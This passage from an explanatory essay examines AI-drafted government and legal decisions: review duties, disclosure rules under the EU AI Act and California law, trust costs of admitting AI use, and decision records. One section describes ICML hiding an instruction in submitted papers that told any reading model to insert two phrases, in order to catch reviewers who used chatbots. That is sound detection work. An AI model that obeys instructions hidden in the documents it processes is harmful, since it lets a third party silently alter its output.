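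This reply is strongest where the duty concerns something the organisation can demonstrate, such as access to the file or results on planted errors. It is weaker where enforcement is limited. Colorado's statute creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties, so a claimant whose reviewer simply repeated the system's answer would depend on the attorney general to act. Until 2030, an organisation also usually gets 60 days to correct a fixable violation.

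The reply also does not rebut Green's point about legitimacy, since a duty can be enforceable and still require too little. In the UK, ministers can change what the duty requires by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could exclude any review by an official who had not opened the file, or declare that spending a minute on the finished letter is enough.

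## Should AI drafting be disclosed, and what record should be kept?

If the warehouse worker doesn't know that AI wrote her refusal, she is unlikely to question how closely anyone read it, whether the law expects one minute of review or twelve. The agency could tell her in the letter. It could instead tell only those who may later correct the decision, such as a supervisor or an appeal tribunal. Or it could tell nobody at first, but store a process record for a tribunal or court to open if she challenges the refusal.

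The claimant needs a few sentences on what the AI did and how to object. A tribunal needs to know how far the reasons reflect the official's own thinking. An investigator asking why the draft discounted the doctor's letter needs the AI's instructions, the draft and the file. An agency can therefore put a notice on every letter without making its prompts public.

### The case for telling the person affected

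The claimant is often the best person to check the facts in her own case. Dr Adé knew that she had never built robot panels, but an officer who had never met her might have believed that she had. The warehouse worker knows that she sent a medical letter, so she can notice if a draft ignores it, while an official may have to search 150 pages to find the omission.

With a notice, she would know to look for invented events, sources that do not exist, and evidence the letter never mentions. Lawyers already look for such errors in each other's filings. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has identified more than 1,700 cases involving material invented by AI. An opponent can answer a false citation in a filing before the court rules, but a false statement in an official decision takes effect at once. "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong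 in it, that's the law," the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel told Axios.

Some legal rights are also of little use unless people are told that AI was involved. A person in Colorado can request human review of a decision that AI influenced, but is unlikely to do so if the letter doesn't mention AI.

### The case against a notice

Judges don't disclose which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and opponents of disclosure notices see no reason to treat a model differently. They argue that if the signer has adopted the text, its origin should not matter. This argument is good on responsibility but weaker on errors, because lawyers know that judges have clerks and roughly what mistakes clerks make. For example, a clerk is unlikely to invent a witness when summarising a transcript.

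Opponents of disclosure also appeal to the confidentiality of deliberation, which Chubut's highest court protected. US agencies can similarly often withhold preliminary drafts so that staff can advise frankly. But this is an argument for keeping drafts and prompts private, not for hiding the use of AI, because telling a claimant that AI wrote the reasons doesn't reveal what the official privately thought.

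The most serious objection is that a notice may not help the person refused. The AI disclaimer in Dr Adé's letter helped explain the error after she found it, but did nothing to prevent it. If an agency puts identical wording on every letter, claimants can't tell which letters to distrust. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and a bare label prompts 30 more people to appeal. If those 30 are no more likely than anyone else to have been wrongly refused, only one or two of the extra appeals should succeed.

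The agency could write a better, more specific notice: "An official decided to refuse your claim. An AI system then wrote the reasons, using the documents listed below. If you sent us something that is not on the list, call this number." Claimants could then see for themselves if the system never received some of their evidence. They could not tell from the list whether the model had ignored a document, so the agency should also show where the letter deals with each one.

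### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it. The duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The warehouse worker's letter falls outside the rule because nobody publishes it. In its July draft guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines published text as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can see, and excludes private professional correspondence. It is less clear whether the rule covers a court judgment posted online, because the Commission counts the administration of justice as a matter of public interest, but a judge writes mainly to settle a dispute. Even if the rule covers judgments,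 one that a judge has properly reviewed would probably need no label.

The Commission's standard for review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving cursory approval is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the final human review, so an author who asks a model to improve the finished text one last time could lose the exemption. However, the guidelines were not binding on publication. According to a covering communication from the European Commission (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

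Article 50(1) requires suppliers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This doesn't help the claimant either, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* limits the requirement to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, such as chatbots.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by an individual decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, under the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The right applies only if the organisation based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the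 right applies even when someone studied the case before signing.

It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original start date as 2 August 2026. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) delays the rules that classify and regulate the listed systems until 2 December 2027, but does not expressly delay Article 86. A claimant can therefore argue that the original date stands, though an agency can reply that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The agency's argument seems slightly stronger. An agency that already uses a system by December 2027 and does not significantly change its design may have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

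A claimant must also know enough to ask for an explanation. Article 26 of the Act should help by requiring organisations to tell people when a listed system makes or assists with decisions about them, but this duty is among those delayed to December 2027. A tool that writes the reasons after an official has decided might escape both duties, because the Act allows some systems that only improve the result of completed human work to count as not high-risk.

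### Notices in California

In California, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services and benefits must put a prominent disclaimer at the start of a letter (Public.Law, *Government Code section 11549.66*). It must also explain how to contact a human employee (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*). Section 11549.66 took effect on 1 January 2025 and contains no exemption for letters that an official has reviewed.

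An agency could still argue that when an official edits and signs a draft, the official, not the AI, is communicating with the claimant. The rule also covers only state agencies, although county offices handle many of California's benefits. A June 2026 hearing on a bill to amend the section was canceled at the request of the bill's author, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026).

Assembly Bill 3030, in force since the same date, sets a looser rule for clinics. They must label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Under this rule, the doctors in Biro's study could have sent their replies without a label, even though they missed most of the errors.

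California's strictest rule, Senate Bill 524, covers police reports, which prosecutors and judges rely on, though the reports are not decisions themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. A report written with AI must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. PolicyRisk's *California SB 524* adds that the police must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, together with a log of who used AI and any recordings the text was based on.

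The California Legislature's analysis of SB 524 defines the first draft as the initial text produced by AI alone. A defence lawyer who obtains it can compare it with the recording and see what the officer changed. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argues that police narratives too often "become the default truth" despite errors or bias. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* describes a duty to keep every draft, but this appears to reflect an earlier version of the bill.

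| Rule | In force | Does it reach an individual decision? | Does human review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Since 2 August 2026 | Not a private letter | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Uncertain | Yes, on request | No |
| California, benefits | Since 1 January 2025 | Probably | No stated exemption |
| California, clinical messages | Since 1 January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
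| California, police reports | Police policies due by 1 January 2026 | No, but it covers evidence for decisions | No, the officer must review and disclose |

Two of these rules don't require a label on AI-drafted text if a person has reviewed it. A reader of an unlabelled text therefore can't tell whether a person wrote it, carefully checked an AI draft, or claims to have checked one.

### What people lose by being honest

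Notice rules often depend on people admitting that they used AI, but admitting it lowers others' trust in them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, that compared trust in professors, designers, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI with trust in those who did not. Disclosure lowered trust in all 13. Students trusted a professor who admitted using AI for grading about 16% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI about 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory, but it fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

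Suppose an official loses d units of trust by disclosing and e units if someone exposes him, which he thinks will happen with probability p. If he cares only about trust, hiding costs him pe on average, and he will disclose only if

p > d/e

If being found out would harm a signer one and a half times as much as disclosing that AI drafted the decision, he will disclose only if he thinks the chance of being found out is above two in three. Automatic logging makes discovery almost certain when he uses the agency's own system, but it doesn't record his use of a chatbot on his phone.

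Claimants should trust AI-drafted letters less if they contain more errors, but some of the distrust appears to be prejudice. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators of German theses preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong. Without labels, the evaluators struggled to tell human-written texts from AI-generated ones.

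Telling reviewers that AI wrote a draft may not make them more careful with it. When Hazra and colleagues revealed the source of the abstracts, researchers no longer edited the human text more than the AI text, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human text rather than more to the AI text.

People may also sign AI text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2024) ran two studies in which 30 and 96 people used a language model to produce personal messages. Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI-generated text, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author either. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the wording. Signing a personal message someone else wrote does little harm, but the signature view assumes that an official who signs a refusal has adopted its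 reasons, when he may privately regard them as the machine's.

Worry about what colleagues will think can also keep people from disclosing AI use at work. *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?* (Xiao et al., 2026) draws on 27 interviews with managers, editors and reporters in Chinese newsrooms. In Ye's account of the study, journalists widely used generative AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but mostly in private. They were often reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editorial standards. Interviews can't establish how common concealment is, and other offices may have different habits. But if benefits officials behave the same way, their agency will not learn which uses work and which cause mistakes.

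### Why labels and detectors do not identify who judged

An organisation that doesn't trust people to disclose AI use can try to detect it, as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did in 2026. Some of its reviewers had to work without language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish the wording of their reviews. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any model that read it to include two specific phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and copied the answer would submit those phrases without knowing why they were there.

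ICML reported that 506 reviewers had broken the strict policy, and it rejected 497 papers on which they were authors, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers chose the two phrases at random from a very long list, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The method missed anyone who deleted the phrases or gave the chatbot only their own notes, so the true number was probably higher. The rejections also penalised co-authors who had not written the reviews.

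The phrases were good evidence that a reviewer had broken a rule but, as Ye argues, not of who had judged the paper. Four benefits officials illustrate why labels have the same limit:

| What the official does | AI label? | Did he judge the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the file, decides, and has AI write the reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Signs a finished AI refusal after a minute | Yes | No |
| Studies the file and writes the letter himself | No | Yes |
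| Copies an old refusal without opening the file | No | No |

A claimant couldn't use even a perfect AI detector to find out whether anyone considered her case. The detector would separate the first two officials from the last two, but she needs to separate the first and third from the second and fourth.

Ye proposes a label that describes the AI's role, which would be more informative than one that says only that AI was used. The official would still have to describe that role accurately, and he might sincerely believe he made his decision before seeing the draft when he had already glanced at it. Checking his account requires a record made at the time of the decision.

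### A process record for the benefit refusal

Suppose the official decides to refuse the warehouse worker and an AI worker writes the reasons. The agency could store the following:

| Item | Who may see it | How long the agency keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The official's dated note of the outcome and main reason, written before the draft | Claimant and tribunal, on appeal | Four years |
| A list of the documents the AI received, with a digital fingerprint of each | Claimant, with the letter (the fingerprints go only to the tribunal) | Four years |
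| The standing instructions, prompt and model version | Tribunal and auditors, and the claimant's lawyer if the tribunal agrees | Four years |
| The first AI draft and the final letter, with the changes marked | Tribunal and auditors, and the claimant's lawyer if the tribunal agrees | Four years |
| The owner of each judgment that could change the outcome | Claimant and tribunal, on appeal | Four years |
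| The times at which the official opened each document | Tribunal, in a contested case | Until the appeal ends or the deadline passes |

The four-year limit matches the period in which the US Social Security Administration can reopen a disability insurance decision for good cause. An agency with a different rule should choose a different limit. It can delete the viewing times earlier because they mainly show how one official handled one case, but it may need the instructions years later to find every claimant affected by a bad instruction.

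A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. It lets the agency prove which version of a medical report the AI received without storing a second copy. It also helps with security, because someone could hide an instruction in a document, as ICML did, and an investigator would need the exact file to find it.

The record would help the tribunal if the claimant appealed. The official's note might read "refuse, examiner more convincing" and be dated two minutes before the draft. The argument that the doctor's letter conflicts with the scan would first appear in the AI draft, and the marked changes would show that the official didn't edit it. The tribunal would then know that he chose the outcome before AI supplied this reason. It could ask him, or the named owner, what in the scan contradicts the twenty-minute limit on sitting. It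 might also look at other claimants' cases because of the standing instruction to prefer the examiner.

If the official had instead started from a finished refusal, the note would be missing or timestamped later than the draft. The viewing times might show that he never opened the doctor's letter, but if he did open it, they wouldn't show whether he read it.

Without such a record, a dispute can become more intrusive. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes a policy that makes staff of the Washington, D.C., courts responsible for their prompts as well as for the finished text. Donald Tunnage, a judge there, told Murph that lawyers increasingly ask to inspect computers to find out how and when someone created a document. An agency that stores prompts in one place can hand over only the prompts for the case in dispute. It needs a clear duty to do so, because the prompts in the humanities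 grants case emerged only after the judge found the government's first record incomplete.

### What the record costs

Software can collect most of the items, but the official has to write the note himself. If each note takes two minutes, forty letters a day add 80 minutes of work, and his time for each review falls from twelve minutes to ten. In Lijo's example, that would raise the share of letters issued with an error from 0.9% to about 1.4%. Writing the note may prevent more errors than the lost time causes, because it makes him think first, but an agency should lower his quota rather than rely on that.

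The record also exposes sensitive information about the claimant, because both the prompt about her back injury and the draft contain health data. Each extra copy needs protection and could leak. Fingerprints reduce the copying, and the agency can require its supplier to delete any copies the supplier holds. California's police law bars AI suppliers from sharing, selling or using police data except in limited circumstances, according to LCW.

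The danger for officials is surveillance. Ye warns that detailed process records can encourage simplistic judgments about effort and push people towards tools that keep no log. A manager who sees that one official spends four minutes on a file and another spends nine may set everyone a target of four. The agency could give managers only office-wide averages and reserve individual viewing times for the tribunal, but a supervisor trying to find out who signs letters unread needs individual data. Planting test errors in drafts would give better evidence of careless review without monitoring each page an official opens.

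Officials may also try to make the record look good. One who expects an appeal can leave a document open while he does something else, or ask a chatbot to write his note. He may also avoid useful ways of working with the AI, such as asking it to draft the opposite outcome as a test, because the claimant's lawyer could later present that draft as proof that the agency thought the claimant deserved the benefit. Under California's police law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement until he signs the final report. An agency could adopt the same rule for decisions, but this would only partly solve the problem, because a tribunal could still read a well-argued draft granting the benefit and find it more convincing than the refusal.
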